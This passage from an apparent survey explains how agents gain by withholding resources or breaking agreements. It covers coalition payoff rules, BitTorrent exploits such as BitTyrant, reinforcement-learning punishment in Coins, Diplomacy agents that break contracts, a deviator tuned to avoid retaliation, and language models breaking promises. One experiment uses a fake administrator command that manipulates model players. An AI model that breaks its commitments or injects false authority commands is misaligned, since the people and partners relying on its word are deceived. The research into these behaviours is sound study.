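Suppose a job worth 1 needs the price agent's list and either of two programs that identify parts, both held by the parts agent. The Shapley value of the list is 2/3 and that of each program is 1/6, so the parts agent gets 1/3. If it hides one program, the list and the remaining program are both essential, and each has a value of 1/2. The parts agent gains because the two programs are substitutes, so declaring both lowers the Shapley value of each. In this example, hiding a program moves 1/6 from the price agent to the parts agent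 without reducing what the group earns.

Dividing the earnings according to the core doesn't reliably solve this. When both programs are declared, the only division in the core gives everything to the list, because if either program got anything, the list and the other program could earn more without it. When the parts agent declares only one program, every division between that program and the list is in the core, so whether the agent gains by hiding the other depends on which division the coordinator picks. One common choice, the least core, maximizes the weakest incentive any coalition has to stay. It gives the parts agent half the earnings, whereas declaring both programs would have earned it nothing.

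Yokoo and colleagues proposed a remedy, the *anonymity-proof core*. For every set of components that agents might declare, the coordinator chooses in advance a division of the earnings that is in the core when each component counts as a separate agent. It must choose these divisions so that no agent is paid more for declaring less. Any such rule pays out all the earnings, gives no group a reason to leave, and makes hiding, false names and collusion unprofitable. Yokoo and colleagues also proved the converse, that every rule with these properties whose payments don't depend on the agents' names is in the anonymity-proof core.

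In the example with two programs, these guarantees lead to an unfair result. An agent that declares both programs must get nothing, so an agent that declares only one must also get nothing. Otherwise, an agent with both would hide one. A parts agent that really has only one program therefore gets nothing for its work, even though the price agent could not do the job without it.

For some jobs no such rule exists, because the anonymity-proof core can be empty even when every set of components has a core division of its own. Yokoo and colleagues report an example with four skills and say that none exists with three. They also say that the anonymity-proof core is never empty under certain conditions, such as convexity, meaning that a component adds at least as much to a larger collection as to a smaller one.

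When the anonymity-proof core is empty, the coordinator cannot remove both every reason to manipulate and every reason to leave at once. Yokoo and colleagues propose falling back on the *least anonymity-proof core*, which always exists. It still makes hiding skills, using false names and colluding unprofitable. Some agents might earn more by leaving, but the rule keeps that gain as small as possible. *A compact representation scheme for coalitional games in open anonymous environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2006) presents a later refinement that also always exists and selects a single way to divide the earnings.

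The guarantee against hiding covers only what the coordinator pays. In the model, a hidden skill earns nothing, but suppose agent A could earn 3 by using skill x privately. Suppose also that a rule pays A 3 when it declares all its skills and 1 when it hides x. Both payments fit core divisions, and A's pay falls when it hides a skill, as the anonymity-proof core requires. But if A hides x and uses it privately, it earns 4 in total instead of 3.

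Yokoo and colleagues suggest that computational difficulty might also protect a group. When the coordinator uses the Shapley value of agents, working out whether an agent would gain by using false names is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This protection is weak against an agent with four or five components, because it can try every way of splitting them.

### Withholding goods in an exchange

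Economists had already found a similar problem in trade, where agents exchange goods instead of pooling them. Each agent declares the goods it has, and a rule redistributes them. Andrew Postlewaite studied such rules in *Manipulation via Endowments* (1979). According to Yi's *Manipulation via Withholding* (1991), he showed that every individually rational and Pareto-optimal rule can be manipulated by an agent that withholds some of its goods and later recovers all of them.

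A rule is *individually rational* if no agent ends up worse off than it would be with the goods it declared. It is *Pareto-optimal* if no other division of the declared goods would make one agent better off without making another worse off. *Full recovery* means that an agent can use the goods it hid as well as those the rule gives it. The theorem implies that for any such rule, there is a situation in which some agent gains by declaring less than it has, but not that withholding is beneficial in every situation.

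*Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) gives a small example of how an agent can gain by withholding. A seller has two units of a good and values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5. A buyer values each unit at 2, so an efficient rule gives the buyer both. If the rule pays the seller the least it would accept, the seller gets 1.5 for declaring both units. If it declares one and hides the other, the rule pays 1 for the declared unit, as if the seller had no other. The seller then uses the hidden unit, which is also worth 1 because it is the only one left, and ends up with 2.

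This rule could remove the temptation by paying the seller more. Postlewaite's theorem is stronger because it covers every way of dividing the gains from trade. According to Lahiri, Postlewaite proved it by constructing one economy in which every Pareto-optimal and individually rational allocation is open to manipulation. Whichever of those allocations a rule chooses, at least one agent is still tempted.

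Yi later proved that the result holds without individual rationality, and also when agents can recover only part of what they hide. For example, a rule that gives everything to one agent can be Pareto-optimal, but every other agent would gain by hiding their goods. If all trade is forbidden, agents never gain by hiding goods, but they also lose all the gains from exchange.

Withholding also benefits the seller in ordinary markets, because it raises the price. In another of Lahiri's examples, with numbers that fit its conditions, one agent has six hours of machine time and another has none. Each agent values its first two hours at 5 per hour and any further hour at 1. When all six hours are on the market, the price is 1 per hour. The seller can keep three hours, worth 11 to it, and sell three for 3, for a total of 14. If it hides three hours, the remaining three are scarce enough to raise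 the price to 5. It can then sell two for 10 and use the other declared hour and the three hidden ones, which are together worth 12 to it. Its total rises to 22, while the buyer's gain falls from 8 to 0.

The honest outcome in this market is in the core, and Lahiri shows that this is true of market equilibria in general. An agent can therefore have a reason to hide something even when the division gives no agent a reason to leave. Lahiri adds that the effect is very small in a competitive economy, because one seller among many can hardly change the price.

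Postlewaite's theorem applies most directly to components that the giver loses by handing them over, such as machine time or stock. An agent that shares data or code keeps its own copy, so this kind of exchange is closer to the pooling that Yokoo and colleagues studied than to trading goods.

### Repeated dealings and anger

In both Lahiri's model and that of Yokoo and colleagues, agents declare what they have only once and never meet again, so no one can punish a withholder later. Lahiri acknowledges that hoarding is mainly a problem that unfolds over time, and that a single-exchange model only approximates it.

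If the three-agent example repeats each month, and B and C leave for good after the first month in which A hides x, A gains 1.67 in that month and loses 1 in each later month. Sharing is then at least as good for A when the continuation probability δ is 0.625 or more. If B and C instead stay and accept 3.5 each, A gets 4 in every later month, just as if it had always shared, and keeps the initial gain of 1.67, so the deal that prevents the split also removes the deterrent to hiding x.

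If shares are flexible, B and C could avoid this problem by staying and demanding the group's entire 8. A would have only its private 3, the same as after a split, while B and C would have 4 each instead of 3.5. In practice they would have to give A a small part of the 8 so that it had a reason to stay, but they could still punish A almost as severely as by leaving, and earn more than if they left.

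B and C can punish A in either way only if they recognise it the next time they meet it. In the open, anonymous settings that Yokoo and colleagues describe, an agent could escape punishment by returning under a new name.

The models also leave out anger. Their agents care only about what they end up with, so B and C would accept any offer above 3.5 each. People often refuse to deal with someone who has deceived them, even when refusing leaves them worse off. If B and C were like this, A could not win them over with a larger share, and knowing that might deter A from hiding x. But if B and C left because they wrongly suspected A of hiding something, the three would lose a total of 2 a month.

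## BitTorrent peers that hide pieces of a file

The file-sharing system BitTorrent has no coordinator to decide what each agent gets, unlike the coalitions that Yokoo and colleagues studied. Programs on users' computers trade pieces of a file, and each program stops uploading to partners that send it too little. Bram Cohen, BitTorrent's designer, explained its rules in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003). By then, the largest groups sharing one file had more than a thousand users.

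### How peers trade pieces

If a thousand people download a file from one server, the server has to send it a thousand times. With BitTorrent, the downloaders send each other the parts they already have. Each computer taking part is a *peer*, and all the peers sharing one file form a *swarm*. A *seed* is a peer that has the whole file and only uploads. The exchange works like this:

1. The publisher cuts the file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each. Peers check every piece they receive against its fingerprint, so a partner can't pass off junk as a piece.
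2. A new peer contacts a *tracker*, a server that replies with a random list of other peers in the swarm, and connects to them.
3. Each peer announces to all its partners which pieces it has, and announces each new piece as soon as it has checked it.
4. A peer picks its first piece at random, to have something to trade quickly. After that it downloads the pieces that the fewest of its partners have. This rule, *rarest first*, gives it pieces that others need and copies scarce pieces before their holders leave.
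5. A peer uploads to only four partners at a time and refuses the rest, which Cohen calls *choking*. Every ten seconds it ranks the partners that need something from it by how fast they have lately been sending it data, averaged over about 20 seconds, and uploads to the fastest.
6. One of the four slots goes to a partner regardless of what that partner has sent. The peer moves this *trial upload* (Cohen's term is "optimistic unchoke") to another partner every 30 seconds.

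A peer can withhold both its upload capacity and pieces of the file. Its partners measure its upload speed, so they notice within seconds when it stops uploading, but they cannot check whether it has announced every piece it holds.

Trial uploads let cooperation start, and restart after it has failed. Without them, two peers that had choked each other would never trade again, because each would be waiting for the other to upload first, and a newcomer with no pieces could never begin. If every peer has 80 partners and makes one trial at a time, a particular partner's turn comes only about once in 40 minutes. But because all 80 partners are making trials too, a peer can expect to be receiving about one at any moment, so it soon finds someone to trade with. If a peer gets nothing from a partner for more than a minute, it stops uploading to that partner except as a trial, which often frees a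 slot for an additional trial.

### How the rule differs from tit-for-tat

Cohen described choking as a variant of tit-for-tat and compared the trial upload to tit-for-tat's cooperative first move. In *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (2008), he called choking "tit-for-tat-ish". In *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008), Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue that choking isn't tit-for-tat and that the difference makes it exploitable. Unlike tit-for-tat, which responds to what a partner did, choking responds to how a partner compares with the others. It works like an auction in which partners bid upload speed for a fixed number of equal prizes.

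Suppose a peer uploads 100 KB/s in four slots of 25 each, and four partners send it 40, 30, 20 and 15 KB/s. The three fastest get 25 each. The partner sending 15 gets nothing unless it has the trial slot, even if 15 is all it can manage, so the rule punishes a slow connection the same way it punishes withholding. The partner sending 40 could cut that to 16 and still get 25. Sharing in every round is the best response to tit-for-tat in a long enough relationship, but the best response to choking is to send just enough to keep the last regular slot.

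### Giving each partner the least it will accept

BitTyrant is a BitTorrent program built to find that minimum. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) first estimated how much more peers were uploading than they needed to. Over 48 hours in April 2006, they observed about 300,000 BitTorrent addresses and estimated their upload capacities. Fast peers gave much more than they got. Peers sending about 250 KB/s to the researchers' program alone were downloading at only about 150 KB/s in total. A model based on these measurements suggested that a peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could cut this to 15 KB/s and lower its chance of getting data back by only 1%. Cutting further, from 15 to 10 KB/s, would lower the chance by roughly 40%.

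BitTyrant estimates how much it must send each partner to get data back, and how much data it then gets. It ranks partners by return per unit sent and uploads to them in that order until it has used up its capacity. It sends 10% less to a partner that has reciprocated for three rounds, and raises its offer by 20% when a partner stops reciprocating.

Choking doesn't deter this kind of probing, because a peer that offers slightly too little loses only a few rounds of data and can then raise its offer. If retaliation were permanent, a peer that kept probing would eventually lose every partner.

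To test BitTyrant, Piatek and colleagues ran it alongside Azureus, an ordinary BitTorrent program, in 114 real swarms, most with 300 to 800 peers. Each program could upload at most 128 KB/s. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast. In 12 swarms the two programs differed by less than 10%, perhaps because slow seeds limited every peer's download speed.

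In this test, BitTyrant withheld upload bandwidth from individual partners but not from the swarm as a whole, since it gave what it held back to other partners. It also asked the tracker for as many peers as it could get, so it received more trial uploads. The test doesn't separate the benefit of those extra uploads from the benefit of uploading less to each partner.

To study the effects of widespread use, Piatek and colleagues built swarms of 350 machines on PlanetLab, a shared network of research computers. When every peer used BitTyrant but still gave its full capacity, downloads became faster on average because fast peers found enough partners sooner. The researchers then imitated selfish users by limiting fast peers to 100 KB/s, beyond which uploading more hardly sped up their own downloads. The average download time rose from 314 seconds to 733 for slow peers, and from 108 seconds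 to 190 for peers with 100 KB/s of capacity. This happened because fast peers withheld capacity they had previously given without getting anything in return. According to Piatek and colleagues, each peer still did better with BitTyrant than without it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Two BitTyrant peers also trade poorly if each keeps testing how little upload the other will accept. The program therefore identifies itself when it connects, and BitTyrant peers gradually raise their uploads to one another as long as the other does the same. Levin and colleagues later varied the share of BitTyrant peers in swarms of about 110 machines. BitTyrant peers downloaded fastest when they were a small minority. As more peers used the program, they competed for the same slots that required little upload in return, and everyone slowed down. The special treatment among BitTyrant peers compensated for this,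 and an all-BitTyrant swarm was still faster than one of ordinary programs.

### Announcing fewer pieces than a peer has

Levin and colleagues found that a peer can also gain by hiding pieces. A partner uploads to a peer only while that peer has pieces the partner needs, so the peer benefits from staying needed for as long as possible.

Suppose peer A has pieces 1 and 2 of a file. Peers B and C have neither, but they both have the same other pieces, which A wants. If A announces both of its pieces, B may take piece 1 while C takes piece 2. B and C can then trade with each other, and neither needs A. If A announces only piece 1, both take it from A. They still have nothing to offer each other, so when A announces piece 2, both trade with A again to get it. A has then traded two pieces with each of them instead of one.

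The general strategy is for A to announce a new piece to a partner only when that partner has lost interest in A, and to choose the piece that most of A's other partners already have or know about. This is nearly the opposite of rarest first. A rare piece would make the partner attractive to others, who might then trade with it instead of with A. Part of A's cost c of sharing a piece is that A is no longer its only source.

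A peer can hide a piece it has but can't claim one it lacks without being caught, and the same is true of skills in a coalition. The choking rule depends only on speed, not on which pieces a peer announces, so a peer that hides pieces but uploads quickly looks like a good partner.

Levin and colleagues tried the strategy on PlanetLab with one peer that joined 20 seconds after all the others. When this peer hid pieces, its partners stayed interested for longer and it finished sooner than when it announced them all. They present this as an example run, so it shows that hiding can speed up a download but not how often or by how much. When every peer hid pieces, downloads took 12% longer on average, because peers lacked the information to choose which pieces to offer each other. The slowdown was no greater because the strategy only delays announcements, and each peer keeps revealing pieces until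 its partner needs one.

Refusing to share a piece at all worked much less well. On a cluster of 25 machines, Levin and colleagues had groups of up to nearly the whole swarm obtain a certain piece early and never announce it, as if to monopolize it. The ordinary peers always got the piece anyway, and earlier than usual, because it looked scarce and peers request the rarest pieces first. When only a few peers hoarded the piece, they finished somewhat sooner than the others, but when about half did, the hoarders finished later. Hoarding by most of the swarm slowed the whole swarm down. The hoarders never tried to demand a lot in return for the piece, so the experiment measures the effects of a failed attempt at monopoly. Such attempts would usually fail, since a single seed that announces everything is enough to break a monopoly.

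### Returning data in proportion

To stop partners from giving the bare minimum, Levin and colleagues proposed replacing the equal slots with proportional shares. A peer divides its upload capacity among its partners in proportion to what each of them sent. If it has capacity B to return, and a partner sends b while all the others together send y, the partner gets

B × b/(b + y).

Their program returns 80% of its capacity in this way and keeps 20% for trying new partners. For the peer with 100 KB/s in the earlier example, the two rules compare as follows, leaving out trial uploads:

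| Partner sends (KB/s) | Gets under choking | Gets under proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 30.5 |
| 30 | 25 | 22.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 15.2 |
| 15 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 16, after cutting from 40 | 25 | 15.8 |

A partner that cuts from 40 to 16 now loses almost half of what it received. The slowest partner is no longer excluded for being slow.

Using false names doesn't help under proportional shares either. The names together send the same total b, so together they get the same return. Under the choking rule, a peer with enough capacity could register several times and win several slots from the same partner.

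Proportional sharing isn't quite a peer's best strategy when every other peer uses it. A peer that knew every partner's capacity and every rival's contribution could do better by ignoring partners that gave little in return. In Levin and colleagues' simulations, though, using that knowledge made downloads less than 1% faster.

Levin and colleagues' proportional-share program was faster than an ordinary BitTorrent program in 20 of 21 real swarms, though BitTyrant was often faster than both. The PlanetLab tests are more informative about exploitation. Among proportional-share peers, a lone BitTyrant peer took 109 seconds on average and a proportional-share peer took 107, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Among BitTyrant peers, a lone proportional-share peer took only 70.5 seconds, compared with 86.9 for another BitTyrant peer. So BitTyrant gained nothing from exploiting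 the proportional-share rule. A swarm of BitTyrant peers was still faster than a swarm of proportional-share peers, which Levin and colleagues attribute to the way BitTyrant peers raise their uploads to each other. No one had shown that this arrangement was safe from manipulation.

Under the new rule, two peers could get stuck taking turns uploading to each other, like two tit-for-tat players after a mistake. If peer P makes a trial upload to Q, Q uploads to P in return in the next round, but P sends nothing in that round because Q sent it nothing in the round before. Levin and colleagues fixed this by averaging each partner's last four contributions.

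Proportional shares don't remove the incentive to hide pieces. Under either rule, partners upload to a peer only while they need something from it, so the peer still benefits from prolonging that need.

### Why the network did not dissolve

The University of Washington released BitTyrant to the public in January 2007, when an estimated 80 million people had BitTorrent software, according to the university's announcement, *BitTyrant makes a turbulent entry into digital filesharing* (2007). Across a swarm, as Cohen had pointed out, total downloads always equal total uploads, so if downloaders give less, either seeds make up the difference or everyone waits longer. Errata Security's *re: BitTyrant* (2007), a blog post by a security company, claimed instead that such a network breaks down as soon as the average user gives only 99% of what they take. Newer software still follows the rule that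 BitTyrant challenged. For example, pkg.go.dev's *choker* (2026), a software package published in March 2026, ranks partners every ten seconds and reserves one slot for a trial.

Withholding did so little damage partly because peers have many alternatives. A BitTorrent program typically keeps 50 to 100 connections open, so a peer that chokes one partner (stops uploading to it) can upload to another, and may well get more in return. It therefore loses little by retaliating, unlike an agent with a single partner. Pairs split all the time, with little effect on the swarm.

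Short memory keeps these splits from becoming long-lasting. Earlier versions of Cohen's rule tracked long-term totals of how much each peer had sent, but performed poorly because the value of bandwidth changes quickly as peers come and go. With a 20-second average, a partner that starts uploading again can regain its slot almost at once, whatever it did before.

Trial uploads use little bandwidth, but they can be exploited like any unconditional forgiveness. In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues modified a program to upload nothing and connect to every peer it could find. In most ordinary public swarms, it downloaded faster than a program that followed the rules. This can only work for a minority of peers, since someone has to supply the data. In *Exploiting BitTorrent For Fun (But Not Profit)*, Liogkas, Nelson and colleagues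 tested three other exploits and found that selfish peers sometimes gained and honest ones lost a little, but the system as a whole did not get considerably worse.

Seeds, the peers that keep uploading after they finish downloading, help make up for what selfish peers fail to give. A peer that has finished has nothing left to gain from its partners, so by the logic of the last round it should leave, and Cohen observed that many do. Others stay, partly out of politeness and partly because the standard program kept uploading until the user closed its window, which might be hours later. *Building Better Incentives for Robustness in BitTorrent* (Nielson, Spare and Wallach, 2011) proposed rewarding seeds by having peers remember good behaviour from one swarm to the next. In the paper's simulations, rewarded peers downloaded up to 50% faster than unrewarded ones. The scheme requires the long memory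 that Cohen's rule does without, but uses it to reward rather than to punish.

Piatek and colleagues give retaliation little credit for BitTorrent's performance. They accept that choking discourages peers from giving nothing, but think the system performs well mainly because a small minority of fast peers give far more than they need to, and because most people run the software unmodified. Levin and colleagues assumed in 2008, more than a year after BitTyrant's release, that the vast majority of the peers they met in real swarms were still running unmodified programs.

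A BitTorrent peer follows fixed rules and withholds only if someone has written a program that does so and a user has installed it. This limits how far the case carries over to agents that choose their own strategies. The libtorrent programming library includes the choking algorithm among its settings, but someone still has to change it. An agent trying to keep its partners trading while uploading as little as possible could find BitTyrant's method by itself, and a swarm of such agents might have few generous members left to exploit.

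## Learning agents that punish broken agreements in Diplomacy

Most tasks don't label actions as cooperation or defection, so an agent has to work out whether its partner has broken their agreement from actions such as turning left or sending a fleet north. By contrast, every move in Axelrod's tournaments was labelled as cooperation or defection, and a BitTorrent program can measure how many kilobytes per second a partner sends.

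### Punishing in proportion to the gain

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) proposed judging an action by how much it earned for the partner. Their agent uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually adjusts to earn more reward. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation.

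Before it meets any partner, the agent trains two policies by playing against a copy of itself. Each copy's reward is its own score when training the selfish policy and the sum of both scores when training the cooperative policy.

The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. If its partner does something that this policy would not have done, the agent simulates many continuations of the game in two versions. The partner takes its actual action in one version and the cooperative action in the other, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference between the partner's average scores in the two versions estimates what it gained by deviating. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k turns and then cooperates again. It picks k, also by simulation, so that the partner loses somewhat more from the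 punishment than it gained by deviating.

In the sharing game, the price agent gains 1 by withholding once, and loses 3 in each round in which neither agent shares. One round of punishment therefore deters it if δ is at least 1/3. In any prisoner's dilemma, k rounds are enough when

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent gains 2 points by breaking an agreement and loses 2 points in each round of punishment. Deterrence therefore takes at least two rounds of punishment, and two are enough only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62.

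Short punishments also reduce the punisher's own earnings much less. At δ = 0.9, one round without sharing lowers the parts agent's expected earnings by 2.7, while permanent retaliation lowers them by 27. However, a partner that always withholds gets a new chance to exploit the punisher after every punishment. With one-round punishments in the sharing game, that partner gains an average of 2 a round and the punisher loses an average of 0.5. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

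The agent was tested in Coins, a game in which two players, each assigned a colour, move around a five-by-five board where coins of both colours appear. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best as a pair when each collects only its own colour. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games per pairing.

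| Agent's rule | Score with a copy of itself | Score of a cooperative partner | Score of a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Proportionate punishment | 63 | 65 | 32 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | −56 | 3 |

When an agent punished in proportion to the breach, its partner earned about twice as much by cooperating as by grabbing every coin. An agent that retaliated permanently did no better than one that was always selfish. It treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a breach, even a harmless one such as taking a different route to the same coin, so it stopped cooperating even with copies of itself.

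The other test game was a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring earned a player 1 point and cost its opponent 2. The evidence from this game is weaker. In the paper's summary, a partner of the proportionate punisher gained 2.5 points by cooperating, but in the full results table, cooperative and selfish partners both scored −4.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's policy in Coins and let a new, selfish agent learn by playing against it. The new agent learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, and to grab every coin it could when its partner was selfish. It learned to cooperate with the proportionate punisher, and both players earned more. The researchers tried to repeat this experiment, but their training method was unstable in Pong.

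### Promised support in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. Each player tries to control a majority of the special provinces called *supply centres*. Players negotiate before each turn, and then all their orders take effect simultaneously. A unit often needs *support* from a neighbouring unit to overcome resistance, and that neighbour may belong to another player.

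A player can withhold support at the last moment. Suppose Red attacks a province because Green has promised to support the attack with an army, but Green uses the army elsewhere. Red's attack fails, and Red learns why as soon as it sees the orders. By then Green may have used the army to take something valuable.

The rules of Diplomacy don't make promises binding, and players negotiate in private, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes. So if Green promises to support Red and doesn't, everyone can see that Green gave no support, but the other five players may not know about the promise.

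### Contracts between agents

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that already played Diplomacy without talking and gave them a way to make agreements. These agents had learned by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They could estimate every player's chance of winning from a given position and chose moves by simulating the next turn. Each agreement, or *contract*, covered only the next turn, and agents could make one under either of two protocols.

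- Under *Mutual Proposal*, the only possible contract is peace. If two players both propose it, neither may attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else to do so. An agent proposes peace if its simulations suggest that this would raise its own chance of winning, and it can be at peace with several players at once.
- Under *Propose-Choose*, a contract fixes every move that two players will make. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, and then chooses a single contract from those it made or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties choose it, so an agent looks for deals that benefit both. It scores a deal by multiplying the two players' gains over what each could expect without it. A deal that adds 4 percentage points to one player's chance of winning and 3 to the other's scores 12, which beats a deal that adds 6 and 1.

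When the agents had to keep their contracts, agents that could negotiate won up to 56% more often than silent agents under the Mutual Proposal protocol, and up to 2.49 times as often under the Propose-Choose protocol.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break contracts. *Baseline Negotiators* still kept every contract and trusted every partner. *Conditional Deviators* made the same contracts, but broke them whenever their simulations predicted that they would gain by doing so while the partner kept its side. They won two to three times as often as the Baseline Negotiators. Breaking contracts brought no lasting penalty, because a Baseline Negotiator would sign a new contract on the next turn with a partner that had just cheated it.

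Breaking a peace contract means attacking, not withholding help, so it is closer to breaking a price truce between rival sellers. Only the Propose-Choose contracts could include promised support, and the published win rates don't separate withheld support from other breaches.

### Walking away and hitting back

The researchers built two kinds of agent that keep their own contracts. When a player breaks a contract with one of these agents, the agent responds for the rest of the game, but only to that player.

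A *Binary Negotiator* makes no more contracts with a player that breaks an agreement, which is a split between only two of the seven players. A *Sanctioning Agent* retaliates by maximizing its own chance of winning minus that player's chance, instead of just its own.

Binary Negotiators greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some line-ups won more often than the deviators, but deviators could still win more often when there were few Binary Negotiators. Sanctioning Agents did better, and when they outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent.

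The two responses have different downsides for the agent that makes them. A Binary Negotiator loses whatever it would have gained from later contracts with the deviator. Under Propose-Choose this is often little, because an agent can have only one contract a turn and can usually make it with another player. Under Mutual Proposal, it gives up a peace agreement that it could have had alongside those with other players, and it may have to guard another border. However, a contract has little value if the other player will break it whenever it can gain by doing so.

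A Sanctioning Agent also makes worse moves for itself. Suppose it has two options, with these chances of winning:

| | Sanctioning Agent | Deviator | Other five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move for itself | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Move that hurts the deviator | 17% | 15% | 68% |

The agent picks the second move because its own chance of winning minus the deviator's is +2 percentage points for that move and −5 for the first. Compared with the first move, the second lowers the agent's chance by 3 points and the deviator's by 10, and the other five players gain those 13 points between them. Each of those five would prefer that someone else did the punishing.

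The published comparisons don't show this loss to the punisher because they average the win rates of all the agents facing the deviators. That average can rise when one agent punishes, even if the punisher's own win rate falls. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that sanctioning hurts the agent that does it when partners break contracts, and that learning agents might stop sanctioning or start breaking contracts themselves. They found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to stable, but not fully stable.

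### A deviator tuned against punishers

A Conditional Deviator is a poor test of punishment because it breaks a contract for even a tiny gain, and so makes enemies early. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tested many pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games with each pair, and kept the pair that performed best.

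The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. When it broke one, it did so around turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. If every game has a single winner, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%.

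The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. It waited to do so until it had a lot to gain and its partners were weak, so the breaches may not have caused the wins. The timing follows the same logic as withholding in a known last round. Nobody knows exactly when a game of Diplomacy will end, but a partner that is about to lose can't do much to punish a breach.

Human players also tend to keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. One reason, according to a professional player's account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), is that lies work only if they are rare, because each one makes the other player less trusting. The player was discussing Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022 to play the full game in ordinary language.

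The Learned Deviator gained only a small advantage, but another deviator could probably gain more. The Learned Deviator considered only two features of the position, and it couldn't go back to keeping its contracts after the first breach. A more flexible agent might find better moments to deviate, or break its contracts with one partner while keeping those with the others.

### Visible breaches and other partners

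Permanent responses worked in Diplomacy although permanent retaliation had failed in Coins, most likely because a Diplomacy contract states exactly which moves it allows. After each turn, an agent compares its partner's orders with the contract, which shows for certain whether the partner broke it. The agent in Coins could only compare its partner's moves with its own idea of how a cooperative partner would move.

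Even rare errors in detecting broken contracts would change the result in Diplomacy. If one in every hundred kept contracts looked broken, a Binary Negotiator would have stopped dealing with half of its honest partners after about 69 contracts with each. Permanent punishment would then be a bad choice, for the same reason that tit-for-tat does badly under noise, and temporary punishment would be safer.

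Neither contracts nor proportionate punishment would reveal that the price agent had left a supplier off its list, because the parts agent doesn't know what a complete list would contain. To punish in proportion, an agent must also be able to simulate the game and know its partner's payoffs.

Diplomacy has seven players, so an agent that refuses to deal with one can still make contracts with five others and, as in BitTorrent, loses little. But the deviator can also turn to those five, and any it hasn't yet cheated will still trust it. This is probably why the punishers did best when they were in the majority. In the main experiments, every game had deviators and only one type of opponent, so the results don't show how a single punisher would do in a group that mostly forgives.

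Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing many games with the same opponents, or keeping track of reputations, might make cooperation more stable. With a reputation system, a player could be wary of someone who had cheated others. But if the agreements were private, the system would have to rely on victims' reports, and a player could falsely accuse a rival.

### Language models' promises

Language models can negotiate in everyday language without a specially designed protocol, but this makes breaches much harder to define. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, and measured how often four of them broke their promises. Each model played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types, and another judged from France's next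 orders whether France had kept them. The table gives the share of promises broken.

| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 25% | 10% | 30% | 23% |
| Not attack, or protect | 34% | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| Join an attack | 62% | 60% | 62% | 78% |
| Support a unit | 74% | 66% | 72% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues think this pattern shows models starting to weigh how much a promise would limit them, and breaking the most limiting ones. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can often keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write one particular order correctly, and the judge counted a failure to act as a breach. In the benchmark games, 6–14% of the models' orders were invalid, and support orders were a frequent source of errors. The standard instructions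 also listed the ways a model could support its own units, but not the ways it could support another player's. Some of the broken support promises were surely strategic, but these figures can't show how many.

The judging is also uncertain. In a check of 50 messages, three differently configured copies of GPT-4o agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests motives more directly, though not in Diplomacy. It puts nine frontier models in simple games with fully specified payoffs, so researchers can see whether a model gained by breaking a public promise. It concludes that models easily break such promises out of self-interest.

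Duffy and colleagues describe one partner's response to a broken promise, though they did not measure such responses. Kimi K2, playing Turkey, gave up Constantinople to Russia, played by OpenAI's o3, in return for a ceasefire. On the next turn, Russia took the city and moved on Ankara. Turkey neither retaliated nor stopped dealing with Russia. It kept asking for cooperation until Russia had eliminated it, and passed on intelligence about Italy as a parting gift.

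Another of their experiments tested whether a player could regain other players' favour by talking to them. Six players, all run by Mistral Small, began as Turkey's enemies, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change their minds. Sincere apologies and lies both worked markedly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator command telling the other players to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. The experiment recorded only how the players rated Turkey afterwards, so it doesn't show whether they would have trusted Turkey when choosing their next move.

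## Language models in repeated games

Language models' responses to a breach are easier to study in simple repeated games than in Diplomacy, because researchers know every payoff and can choose when to make one player defect.

### GPT-4 after one defection

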